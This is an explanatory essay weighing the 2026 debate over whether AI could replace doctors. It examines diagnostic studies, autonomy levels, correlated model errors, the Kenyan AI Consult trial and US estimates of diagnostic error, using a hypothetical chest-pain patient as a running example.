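# Can AI Fully Replace Doctors? Unequal Costs of Error and Mistakes Shared by Every Copy

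## What it would mean for AI to replace a doctor

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that does work that once required a clinician's trained judgement, such as finding disease in a scan, estimating a risk, suggesting a diagnosis or adjusting a dose. Doctors have used such programs as aids for decades. Whether a program could replace a doctor is a newer question, which became a public dispute in the United States in 2026. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that four authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August that AI working alone may soon give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, took the opposite position that month, arguing in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) that physicians' tasks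 will change but their responsibilities will not. At the end of September, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI could offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Landi's *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (2026) reported his remark and an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care.

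Full replacement would mean that an AI system does a doctor's whole job, including making the final decision, and that no clinician reviews the case.

### Three claims in one

People who say AI can replace doctors may mean any of three things, and they often offer evidence for one as if it supported the others.

The most modest claim is that an AI system does a given task as well as a doctor or better. Kennedy's remark and most of the published comparisons fall into this category. For example, researchers writing in *Nature* in 2026 tested a system named MIRA on the electronic records of emergency patients. NDTV's *AI Matches And Even Beats Doctors In Some Medical Tasks* gives its diagnostic accuracy as 87.1% on more than 500 cases, against 78.1% for a panel of physicians. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* gives 87.8% on 311 cases, also against 78.1% for the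 physicians. Both reports put the system nine or ten points ahead, on a task where the facts of the case were already recorded.

Coverage is the larger claim that AI can do every task in the job. McKinsey's figure is a coverage estimate, and even if it is correct, people would still provide roughly four fifths of outpatient care.

Doctors also take responsibility for decisions. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI matches or beats doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that a clinician must still be responsible for the decision that follows (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Good doctors often depart from the guideline because the trials behind it enrolled different people or didn't measure what the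 patient wants, and somebody has to answer for that choice. Parsons and Rodman add that a person who expects to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

The liability half of that argument is weaker, because a hospital or a software company could, in principle, accept liability and pay for mistakes, although Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* notes that who would be liable remains largely unaddressed. A stake in the decision is harder to transfer. But whether a stake improves decisions is an empirical question, and it can also make them worse, as when a doctor orders a needless scan for fear of a lawsuit. Parsons and Rodman also say ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision, so human oversight doesn't provide it when a doctor signs off a long queue of AI decisions without thinking about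 them.

### The parts of the job, and a patient with chest pain

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman messages her clinic at nine in the evening. She has had a tight feeling in the middle of her chest since supper, and an antacid has helped a little. She asks whether it can wait until morning.

Someone has to take her history by asking what the tightness feels like, whether it spreads to her arm or jaw, whether climbing stairs brings it on, and what illnesses run in the family. Someone has to examine her by checking her pulse and blood pressure and listening to her heart and lungs. She then needs tests, probably an electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle. Diagnosis means ranking the possible causes (a heart attack, a clot in the lung, acid reflux, a strained muscle) and choosing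 one to act on. Treatment might be more antacid or urgent drugs against clotting. If an artery is blocked, a cardiologist may need to thread a thin tube into it and open it. Following up means finding out later in the week whether the pain came back. At several of these points, someone has to make the decision with her. For example, if she looks after a husband with dementia, spending a night in hospital on a small suspicion could cause problems at home that no guideline lists.

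Medical schools use a longer list. In 2014 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) published thirteen activities that every graduate should be able to perform on entering residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Vanderbilt School of Medicine's summary, *Core Entrustable Professional Activities*, includes many of the same tasks and adds writing the record, handing a patient over to the next team, working with other professions and spotting failures in the hospital's own systems. Chest pain is listed first among the complaints that a new resident should recognise as urgent.

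The *JAMA* paper claims an advantage for AI in gathering information, diagnosing, selecting tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic disease. For the woman with chest pain, this list leaves out the physical examination, any procedure and the decision she has to share in. There is little dispute about procedures, since even the paper accepts, according to Medical Economics, that current robots cannot perform surgery or a colonoscopy autonomously.

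People disagree about whether AI can take a patient's history. In *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026), Lee Schwamm, a neurologist at Yale, gives the example of a patient who says he woke up dizzy, with a "dead" arm. "Dizzy" could mean faint or that the room was spinning, and "dead" could mean numb or weak. Patients sometimes call a partly paralysed arm numb, so Schwamm pricks it with a pin to find out. He argues that an AI system works from the data it gets and cannot extract that information itself.

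Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, made a related point using an Oxford study in which AI did substantially worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a prepared clinical summary. Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who co-wrote the *JAMA* piece, replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They object that the laypeople were relaying somebody else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of my life" could reach the AI as a bad headache. They point to AMIE, a Google system that expert physicians rated above doctors at drawing out complaints (97% favourable against 50%). Their objection to the Oxford study is fair, but AMIE's patients were actors, who did not have the symptoms either. Better evidence comes from a study of 461 real visits, also cited by Emanuel and Baker-Butler,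 in which the AI questioned the patients itself and still made better treatment recommendations than the physicians. Wachter now expects AI to solve this part of the problem eventually, but he still disagrees with them about what doctors bring beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment, and how much patients will go on valuing it. Neither side's evidence addresses Schwamm's pin.

### Kinds of system

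Most of what people call medical AI is one of four kinds of software. An image classifier takes an image, such as a photograph of the retina, and returns one label from a fixed list. A risk score turns a patient's measurements into a number, such as the chance of a heart attack within ten years. These two each do one task, and testers can check them against many cases with known answers.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out instructions in ordinary language. A retinal classifier can't take a question about chest pain, but an LLM will respond to almost anything, which makes it harder to test. LLMs are generative systems, meaning they compose new content such as text or images. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such systems can give different responses to similar inputs.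 The woman's message might therefore get one reply if she mentions the antacid first and another if she mentions it last.

Some LLMs search a library of medical papers and guidelines, then base their answer on what they find. A reader can check the citation, though the system may still pick the wrong passage or misread the right one. OpenEvidence, a program for doctors, works this way. According to a podcast summary from KevinMD (2026), it has displaced UpToDate, long the standard reference tool, as doctors' first choice for looking things up.

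The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. MedTech Dive reports that none of them is generative, but *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the engineering and regulatory consultancy Innolitics, counts UpDoc as an LLM device that the agency cleared in December 2025. UpDoc gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. The two sources may disagree only about labels, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as using an LLM for the conversation and a fixed protocol to set the dose.

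### Degrees of autonomy

Any of these systems can be given one of three degrees of power over a patient. When a system advises, a clinician reads its output and decides. When it acts under review, it prepares an action, such as a prescription, referral or reply, and a clinician approves it before it takes effect. When it acts alone, its output takes effect on the patient without a clinician approving it first, which makes it autonomous. For the woman with chest pain, a system that advises might send a note to the nurse on duty, one that acts under review might put a draft reply in the nurse's queue, and one that acts alone might send a message to the woman's phone.

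American billing rules use the word more loosely. In AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of the codes that US doctors bill with, the association sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The earlier edition, AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), has an example of each: an ECG-based risk assessment, an estimate of blood flow in the coronary arteries, and retinal imaging. The autonomous category then divides into levels:

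- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician or other qualified professional must accept or reject it. By the definition above, this is advice.
- At Level II the professional gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it happens, for instance through an alert.
- At Level III the action starts automatically and continues unless a professional steps in, with someone reviewing the software's performance over time.

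Level II is awkward because, if nobody reads the alert, the action goes ahead even though no clinician has approved it. Even Level III keeps a professional watching, so full replacement lies beyond the top of the scale. These categories matter in practice, since the panel that maintains the codes has accepted 43 AI codes, up from one in 2021, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

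In August 2026 the FDA suggested a scheme that adds a second dimension, the consequence of relying on a wrong output. The paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is for discussion only and is not guidance. In its examples, as Innolitics reports them, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the system only supplies information. The FDA would judge such an answer by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. It may also rank patient-facing systems higher because patients cannot check the output. This seems right, because if the woman reads that she can wait until morning, and waits, the system has in effect acted alone.

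### Models, copies and updates

An LLM or a modern image classifier is a model made up of a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Every clinic that uses the same model runs a copy of the same numbers, usually inside a product that adds its own instructions, limits and sources. An update replaces the numbers, or the instructions around them, in every copy that receives it.

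A cardiologist may develop a bad habit alone or share it with the people she trained beside, and a colleague down the corridor may well not have it. But if a new version of a model gives too much weight to relief from an antacid, every clinic using that version will tend to make the same mistake with the same kind of patient, starting the same evening.

Copies of a model can still behave differently, for two reasons. Generative models usually pick words with some randomness, so two copies can answer the same message differently, though they share the same tendencies. A product maker can also keep its product on an older version of the model for a time, which Innolitics advises its readers to negotiate. Otherwise, the maker may not control when the model changes. The FDA asks in its paper how to handle changes made by the underlying model's developer rather than the company selling the medical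 device. Innolitics had earlier proposed rerunning a fixed set of test cases every night to catch unannounced changes.

### Errors and harms

An error is a wrong answer or action, and harm is what happens to the patient. Either occurs without the other more often than one might expect.

An answer to a yes-or-no question can be wrong in two ways. A false negative means telling a patient who has the condition that she doesn't, or treating her as if she doesn't. A false positive means making the opposite mistake with a patient who doesn't have it. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain message a clinic, 50 of them have a heart emergency, and an AI system sorts the emergencies from the other cases. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

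| | Heart emergency | No heart emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the emergency department | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Told to wait | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system catches, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears, here 760 out of 950, or 80%. The system makes 195 errors, with 5 false negatives and 190 false positives.

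A program that tells all 1,000 people to wait would make only 50 errors. It would be right 95% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the first system, but it would miss every heart emergency. A single accuracy figure can hide this failure completely. Raising sensitivity also tends to lower specificity, because a system that sends more borderline patients to hospital will catch more emergencies but raise more false alarms. The FDA paper counts failures in both directions and treats sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm in itself. How many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

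An error of omission is a failure to do something the patient needed, and an error of commission is taking or recommending an action that harms her. These categories only partly overlap with false negatives and false positives. A missed heart attack usually leads to an omission, since nobody starts treatment. But a system can also diagnose the heart attack correctly and then commit an error of omission by failing to arrange the follow-up visit, or an error of commission by recommending a drug to which the patient is allergic.

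Not every error causes harm. If the woman's daughter overrules the message and drives her to hospital, the message is still a false negative, but the heart attack gets treated. Harm can also occur without error, as when a well-chosen drug causes a side effect that nobody could have predicted in her. Scoring diagnoses against a reference answer, as in the MIRA comparison, measures error but not how much harm those errors would have done.

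## The argument that AI alone would give better care

The August essay in *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, is by Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and health-policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Neal Khosla; and Neal's father, Vinod Khosla. They conclude that autonomous AI probably will. The essay is an opinion piece, but it draws on a review of studies published since January 2024.

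Emanuel once rejected this view. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Vinod Khosla told him at conferences in the 2010s that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, and Emanuel dismissed this as nonsense because he thought the work was too complex. About a year ago, Robert Wachter sent him the manuscript of *A Giant Leap*, a book on AI in medicine. Emanuel began reading the research and then brought in Khosla, who suggested adding his son.

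The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* points out that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. It also notes that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in health companies. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who has often criticised such conflicts, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a good reason to examine the studies behind the argument closely.

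### Three premises and a forecast

The argument starts from the claim that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: taking a history, listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis), choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.

Emanuel and his co-authors argue that the gap will probably widen, because models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on them may lose skill. They add that once a system is better than people at a task, human corrections tend to make its results worse. They conclude that AI alone may soon give better care at these five tasks than doctors do, whether or not the doctors use AI, and that it will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" real workflows by 2030.

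The argument depends mostly on the comparison with physicians. Adding a doctor lowers an AI system's performance only where the system was already better, so if the evidence on the five tasks is weak, there are few tasks to which the claim about human review clearly applies. The claim that the gap will widen extends the argument from today's studies to 2030 and to tasks where AI is not yet ahead, such as radiology. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of the essay for clinicians, reports that the four make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

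The conclusion covers only thinking tasks in some workflows, which is narrower than much of the reaction to it suggests. When Emanuel returned to the subject in a September op-ed, he put this limit in the title, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026). Someone could accept every step of the argument and still expect hospitals to employ many doctors.

### The AMA, the American College of Physicians and Wachter

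The AMA prefers "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", to stress that the software assists a doctor. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked Axios whether anybody with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. The question is fair, but it concerns what patients want rather than whether a doctor or an LLM would treat them better. Whyte's objections to the evidence are stronger. According to TecnoAndroid, he says that many of the studies are simulations or lack blinding (so the people scoring the answers may know which came from a machine), and that some don't support the thesis at all. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast is about the next four years.

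Whyte has also written that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks", but that medicine is not a collection of tasks. If that is the AMA's real position, better scores on the five tasks won't change it, and the disagreement is about what else a doctor's job involves.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists, wants to keep AI in "a supportive role", with physicians still making the decisions. This is a position on what should happen, so it is compatible with AI being better at diagnosis. But if AI is better, the ACP would need to explain what patients gain from having a doctor decide that makes up for the lost accuracy. Responsibility might be part of the answer, or protection against rare and severe mistakes.

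Wachter's position is closer to Emanuel's than the AMA's or the ACP's is. In *A Giant Leap* he predicts that the best care will come from doctors who use AI, while AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". The book also classes diagnosis as a high-risk, low-feasibility use of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*. But he agrees with what he takes to be the essay's main premise, that AI will often outperform people when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. On a health-policy podcast in May, KFF's *AI* (2026), he discussed whether the doctor of the future will be a "clinician curator" instead of a diagnostician.

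### How good the evidence on the five tasks is

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) is the study that best supports the claim about diagnosis. It began as a preprint, and *Science* published the final version in 2026. The researchers, most of them at Harvard and Stanford, tested two early reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-preview (released in September 2024) and o1 (December 2024). Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering.

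They ran five experiments on written cases and one on real emergency patients. The written cases included 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are hard by design. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of them, and its first guess was right in 52%. Because the journal's cases are public, the model might have seen some in training. To check, the team compared its accuracy on cases published before and after its training data ended. It scored 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

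Several of the experiments compared the model directly with physicians. These are the preprint's figures:

| Test | Size | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks for written reasoning | 80 responses from 20 cases | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 80 (resident) |
| Choosing the next steps in care | 5 cases | 86% | 34% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, unpublished cases | 6 cases | 97% | 74% |
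| Emergency patients, at triage | 79 patients | 65.8% | 54.4% and 48.1% |
| Same patients, after the emergency doctor saw them | 79 patients | 69.6% | 60.8% and 50.6% |
| Same patients, on admission | 79 patients | 79.7% | 75.9% and 68.4% |

The most dramatic results, those for written cases, are weaker evidence than they appear. The physicians' scores came from earlier studies, so the graders in 2024 marked only the model's answers and must have known it. One test used only five cases and another only six. On the six unpublished cases, the 23-point difference in median scores did not quite reach statistical significance.

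The emergency test is better. Two senior physicians and the model each gave a second opinion on the same randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital, and two other physicians scored the opinions without knowing who had written them. The blinding worked, since when asked to guess the source, both graders answered "can't tell" for more than four in five of the opinions. The published version covers 76 patients. Hindustan Times reports that at triage the model was right or very close for 67% of them, compared with 55% and 50% for the two senior physicians.

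The difference between 67% and 55% is about nine of the 76 patients. That is a real advantage if it holds up elsewhere, but it comes from one hospital and a comparison with only two doctors, who can't represent the profession. The model's lead over the better doctor also shrank as more information came in, from 11 percentage points at triage, when the least was known about the patient, to 4 on admission. A second opinion may help most at triage, which is also when a doctor would normally find out more.

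Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions mostly concern how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. Somebody who can't name the cause of the woman's chest pain but sends her in for an ECG has done better than somebody who correctly ranks reflux as the most likely cause and tells her to wait.

The preprint with "superhuman" in its title also tested o1-preview on diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Physicians in an earlier study had marked these diagnoses in 20 teaching cases, and 18 of the cases had at least one. Working from the triage information alone, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them per case, but in a quarter of cases it listed about 62% or fewer. Its results were not significantly better than those of the physicians, the residents or the older GPT-4. The model was far ahead of doctors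 on the quality of its written reasoning in the same set of cases, but that lead did not clearly extend to these life-threatening diagnoses. Eighteen cases are too few to rule out a real advantage.

The MIRA study, which Ferber and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, compared the system with physicians on 311 emergency cases. The system led by nearly ten percentage points, which means it got about 30 more cases right. Brodeur and colleagues found the same kind of lead on a quarter as many patients.

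Both studies gave the AI a record that people had already started to fill in. In a comment beneath Prasad's post, a reader identifies a problem with this that most of the studies leave out. A nurse took the blood pressure in the Boston emergency notes and decided which of the patient's remarks to write down. If the nurse got something wrong, the model and the two doctors all reasoned from the same mistake. But the reader goes too far in arguing that in every study where a model beats doctors, a human expert gathered the case, checked it and made it consistent before the model saw it. The Boston notes were unedited, and Google's AMIE and the AI in the study of 461 real visits questioned patients themselves.

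AMIE provides much of the evidence on gathering information and some of the evidence on treatment. Across 159 simulated consultations, the expert raters also preferred it to primary care physicians at asking about symptoms in other parts of the body (88% favourable against 35%) and taking a medication history (68% against 45%). Its weakest result was on family history, where it was rated favourably half the time, against 21% for the physicians. epocrates reports that AMIE prescribed appropriately in 90% of cases, against 37% for the physicians.

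The 37% result should raise some suspicion about the test. If licensed primary care doctors really chose inappropriate treatment for almost two thirds of their patients, the consequences would be hard to miss. More likely, typing to an actor doesn't bring out what doctors normally do, or the scoring rewarded complete, guideline-based plans, the kind an LLM writes easily and a busy doctor doesn't write down. AMIE may still be better, but the size of the gap probably reflects the test's format as much as the doctors' ability.

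The essay cites several other large differences, which Medical Economics describes:

- OpenAI's o3 named the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists managed 15.9% on a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system reached the right answer about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, at a 19.1% lower cost per case. The physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
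- In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days. Patients under standard care took more than 56.

The Microsoft comparison was unfair to the doctors, since hardly any doctor works under those conditions. The insulin trial deserves more attention than it has had, because it randomised real patients and measured something close to their health, although with only 16 people in each arm. It involved one drug and one target number, so it is evidence for handing over a narrow task.

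In the study of 461 real visits, the AI made better treatment recommendations than the doctors, but the study has limits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler didn't mention in their reply to Wachter. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the patients were using virtual urgent care, mostly for simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and that the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low.

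Emanuel and his co-authors admit that most of their evidence is simulated. They also mention a few studies since 2024 in which physicians did as well as AI or better, including on patients with atypical features and on paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. They rely on GPT-4 elsewhere, so this looks like a double standard, but it is partly defensible. If an old model beat doctors, a newer one probably would too, but an old model's loss is weak evidence about newer ones. This reasoning works as long as newer models are better at everything that matters.

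### Whether the gap will widen

Brodeur and colleagues also report results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so their paper gives a rough measure of how much models improved in a year and a half. On 70 of the journal's puzzles, the share with an exact or very close diagnosis rose from 72.9% with GPT-4 to 88.6% with o1. On the five cases about next steps, the score rose from 42% to 86%. OpenAI has replaced o1, a 2024 model, more than once, and epocrates notes the same of all the models in the main studies. The published scores are therefore probably lower than current models would get on the same tests, which weakens objections to the essay based on o1's mistakes.

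However, the improvement was uneven. The researchers asked o1-preview to estimate how likely a disease was before and after a test result, using five questions that 553 practitioners had also answered. It did about as well as GPT-4, except on a stress test for heart disease, where it came closer to the reference range. It was also not significantly better than GPT-4 at listing the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. A system would need both skills to decide alone whether chest pain can wait until morning. The evidence up to late 2024 therefore supports rapid progress in naming diagnoses and planning care, but there is much less evidence of progress in estimating risk.

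Models also can't pull much further ahead on some of the tests, where they already score 97% or get full marks 78 times out of 80. If the gap keeps growing, it will have to be on harder material, such as incomplete records, unusual patients and cases that develop over several weeks.

The other half of the prediction is that doctors will get worse. Deskilling is a serious concern, but it would widen the gap between AI and doctors without improving anyone's care, so a lead that AI gained this way by 2030 would not be a good reason to favor the process that produced it.

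The essay's argument also depends on AI alone becoming better than doctors who use AI, but those doctors get the new models too. In an AMA survey from March 2026, reported in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), 81% of physicians said they use AI in their work, twice the share in 2023. Much of this use is for writing notes and finding research. Better models may improve these doctors' performance, or the doctors may ignore the better advice. Better diagnostic scores can't settle this, because it depends on how people behave when they review a machine's output.

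### From better answers to healthier patients

None of the diagnosis studies above followed patients to see whether they recovered. The largest randomised trial of an LLM in ordinary care to do so took place in Kenya and tested a tool called AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results.

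The trial took place in 16 clinics around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a primary care company. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, provide most of the care there. AI Consult works inside the electronic record. According to an earlier Penda study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), it checks the clinician's notes at points such as diagnosis and treatment, then shows a green, yellow or red signal, where red means the clinician should review the decision. The software used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). GPT-4o is older than o1 and is not a reasoning model.

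Researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who had just seen the AI's advice on one patient would be likely to remember it when treating the next. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

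Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. In Kawangware the trial analysed 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while in Pipeline it analysed 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages reflect differences between clinics as well as any effect of the AI, and the adjustment tries to separate the two.

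Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool most likely led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the range included zero, so the result is compatible with either no benefit or a modest one. They found no sign that the tool was unsafe. Independent reviewers attributed none of the study's 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths) to the AI.

Clinicians' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits, the odds that the diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But the trial found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure and started treating it.

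Ranji uses the trial as a warning in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, which the University of California, San Francisco published in response to the *JAMA* essay. Health researchers have long divided the quality of care into structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Hospitals spent decades measuring processes because they are easier to count. Some processes turned out to be strongly linked to patients' health, but others became standard on weak evidence. Ranji thinks research on AI is repeating this mistake. Nearly all the studies in the essay measure a process, such as diagnostic accuracy or agreement with a guideline, and in Kenya the process improved but the outcome didn't detectably change.

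The best reply is that the trial did not test the essay's proposal, because AI Consult could only advise clinicians. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The experts judged the clinician's response to the advice unjustified 71.6% of the time. Emanuel could reasonably say that clinicians in Kenya wasted good advice, and that a newer model would have given even better advice.

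I expect a system acting on its own would have changed more treatments, but I'm less sure it would have changed more outcomes. Only about 2% of patients in the control group had a treatment failure, and many infections clear up whatever anyone prescribes, so there was little room for improvement. The system would also have acted on its own bad advice. The experts judged 42 of the 1,000 alerts somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and in the trial a clinician decided whether to follow them. We can't tell from the trial how many of the 42 would have hurt somebody.

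The comparison also might not hold in richer countries. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the findings need testing where standards of care are already high. A tool has fewer mistakes to catch in those places. But a Kenyan patient's realistic alternative may be an overworked clinical officer with no senior colleague to ask, so autonomous AI could be worth having in Kenya well before it is as good as a specialist in Boston.

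The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the claim "remains unproven" because the essay lacks evidence from real care. Emanuel accepts that this evidence is missing. He told Southwick that AI needs testing in real clinics, but that a lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment is holding the tests back. He also pointed out that nobody knows precisely how often doctors get diagnoses wrong, so the comparison lacks a reliable human error rate too. Both points are fair and explain why the evidence doesn't exist yet, but they don't make the prediction any more certain. The studies make it likely that current AI can match or beat many doctors at working out what is wrong from a written case, but whether patients would be healthier if it then acted alone is still mostly a guess.

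### What the five tasks leave out

The list leaves out anything that requires a body. Narang (2026), commenting on the *Science* study, notes that clinical practice depends on sights and sounds that a text-based test can't include. Njeri, a clinical officer at one of the Kenyan clinics, told Michigan Public that she heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining a baby. It was a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri credited the AI, saying she would have missed the problem on any other day. But if she hadn't listened to the baby's chest, the software would have had nothing about the heart to check.

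Some of the omissions are conversations. Wachter mentions telling a patient that the prognosis is bad and helping someone make the choice that is right for them. He compares doctors to doormen, whom people expected to disappear when automatic doors arrived. Doormen still work in expensive buildings because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doctor involved, unlike keeping a doorman, might kill people if the doctor makes the decisions worse. Prasad adds that an oncologist may spend only about 5% of the week on long end-of-life conversations, and that a nurse or a palliative care doctor could have many of them.

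These replies are good ones if the conversation can be separated from the decision. Sometimes it can, as when a nurse comforts a patient after software has picked the antibiotic. But when a man with advanced cancer is choosing between another round of chemotherapy and going home, the correct treatment depends partly on what he says about his life. A system could score perfectly on the fourth task on the list, prescribing in line with guidelines, and still give him a treatment he would have refused.

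Care also has to continue when the computers stop. Emanuel himself told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without AI during a power cut or a cyberattack. That need is hard to reconcile with a plan to hand routine decisions to machines, because doctors stay skilled by making those decisions.

In the virtual urgent care study, the AI declined more than one patient in five, even though the researchers had already limited the study to simple complaints. The declined cases would presumably be harder than average, so a clinic that used the AI for everyone else would still need a doctor, and probably a skilled one, to treat them.

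## How doctors fail and how models fail

Emanuel is right that nobody has a precise error rate for doctors, but researchers have produced several rough estimates. These leave little doubt that doctors miss dangerous diseases often enough for a better system to be worth having. They also show that the misses are concentrated in particular diseases, so anyone who claims that AI is better than doctors needs to specify which diseases they mean.

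### How often diagnosis goes wrong

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after a misdiagnosis. The team started with fifteen diseases that are dangerous to miss: five vascular events such as stroke, five infections and five cancers. They estimated the number of new US cases of each disease in a year from a sample of 21.5 million hospital stays and the national cancer registries. They then multiplied that number by the share of cases that doctors miss or diagnose late, and by the share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability. For stroke, 952,000 cases and a miss rate of 17.5% give about 166,000 missed strokes, of which about 94,000 do serious harm.

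Adding the other diseases in the same three groups brought the total to 603,000. In earlier clinical studies, these groups accounted for 75.8% of serious diagnostic harm, so the team divided by 0.758 to include all other diseases. The result was 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities, and the plausible range for the total was 598,000 to 1,023,000.

On these figures doctors miss 11.1% of cases in the three groups, and 4.4% of the patients come to serious harm as a result. The risk per visit is far smaller, below 0.1%, because few visits involve a dangerous disease. The miss rate also varies enormously from one disease to the next:

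| Disease | New US cases a year | Missed or diagnosed late | Seriously harmed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| Blood clot in a vein or the lung | 320,000 | 20.4% | 10.9% |
| Bulging or torn aorta | 96,000 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 36.7% |

Several of these diseases could explain the chest pain of the woman who messaged her clinic. Doctors catch more than 98% of heart attacks in time, but they miss about one clot in five and more than one damaged aorta in three. If an AI system took over all these patients and missed half as many damaged aortas as doctors do, it would catch about 17,000 more of them a year. But if it also missed 5% of heart attacks, it would miss about 43,000 more of those than doctors do. An AI system has a lot of room to improve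 on doctors at the rarer diseases, but very little at heart attacks.

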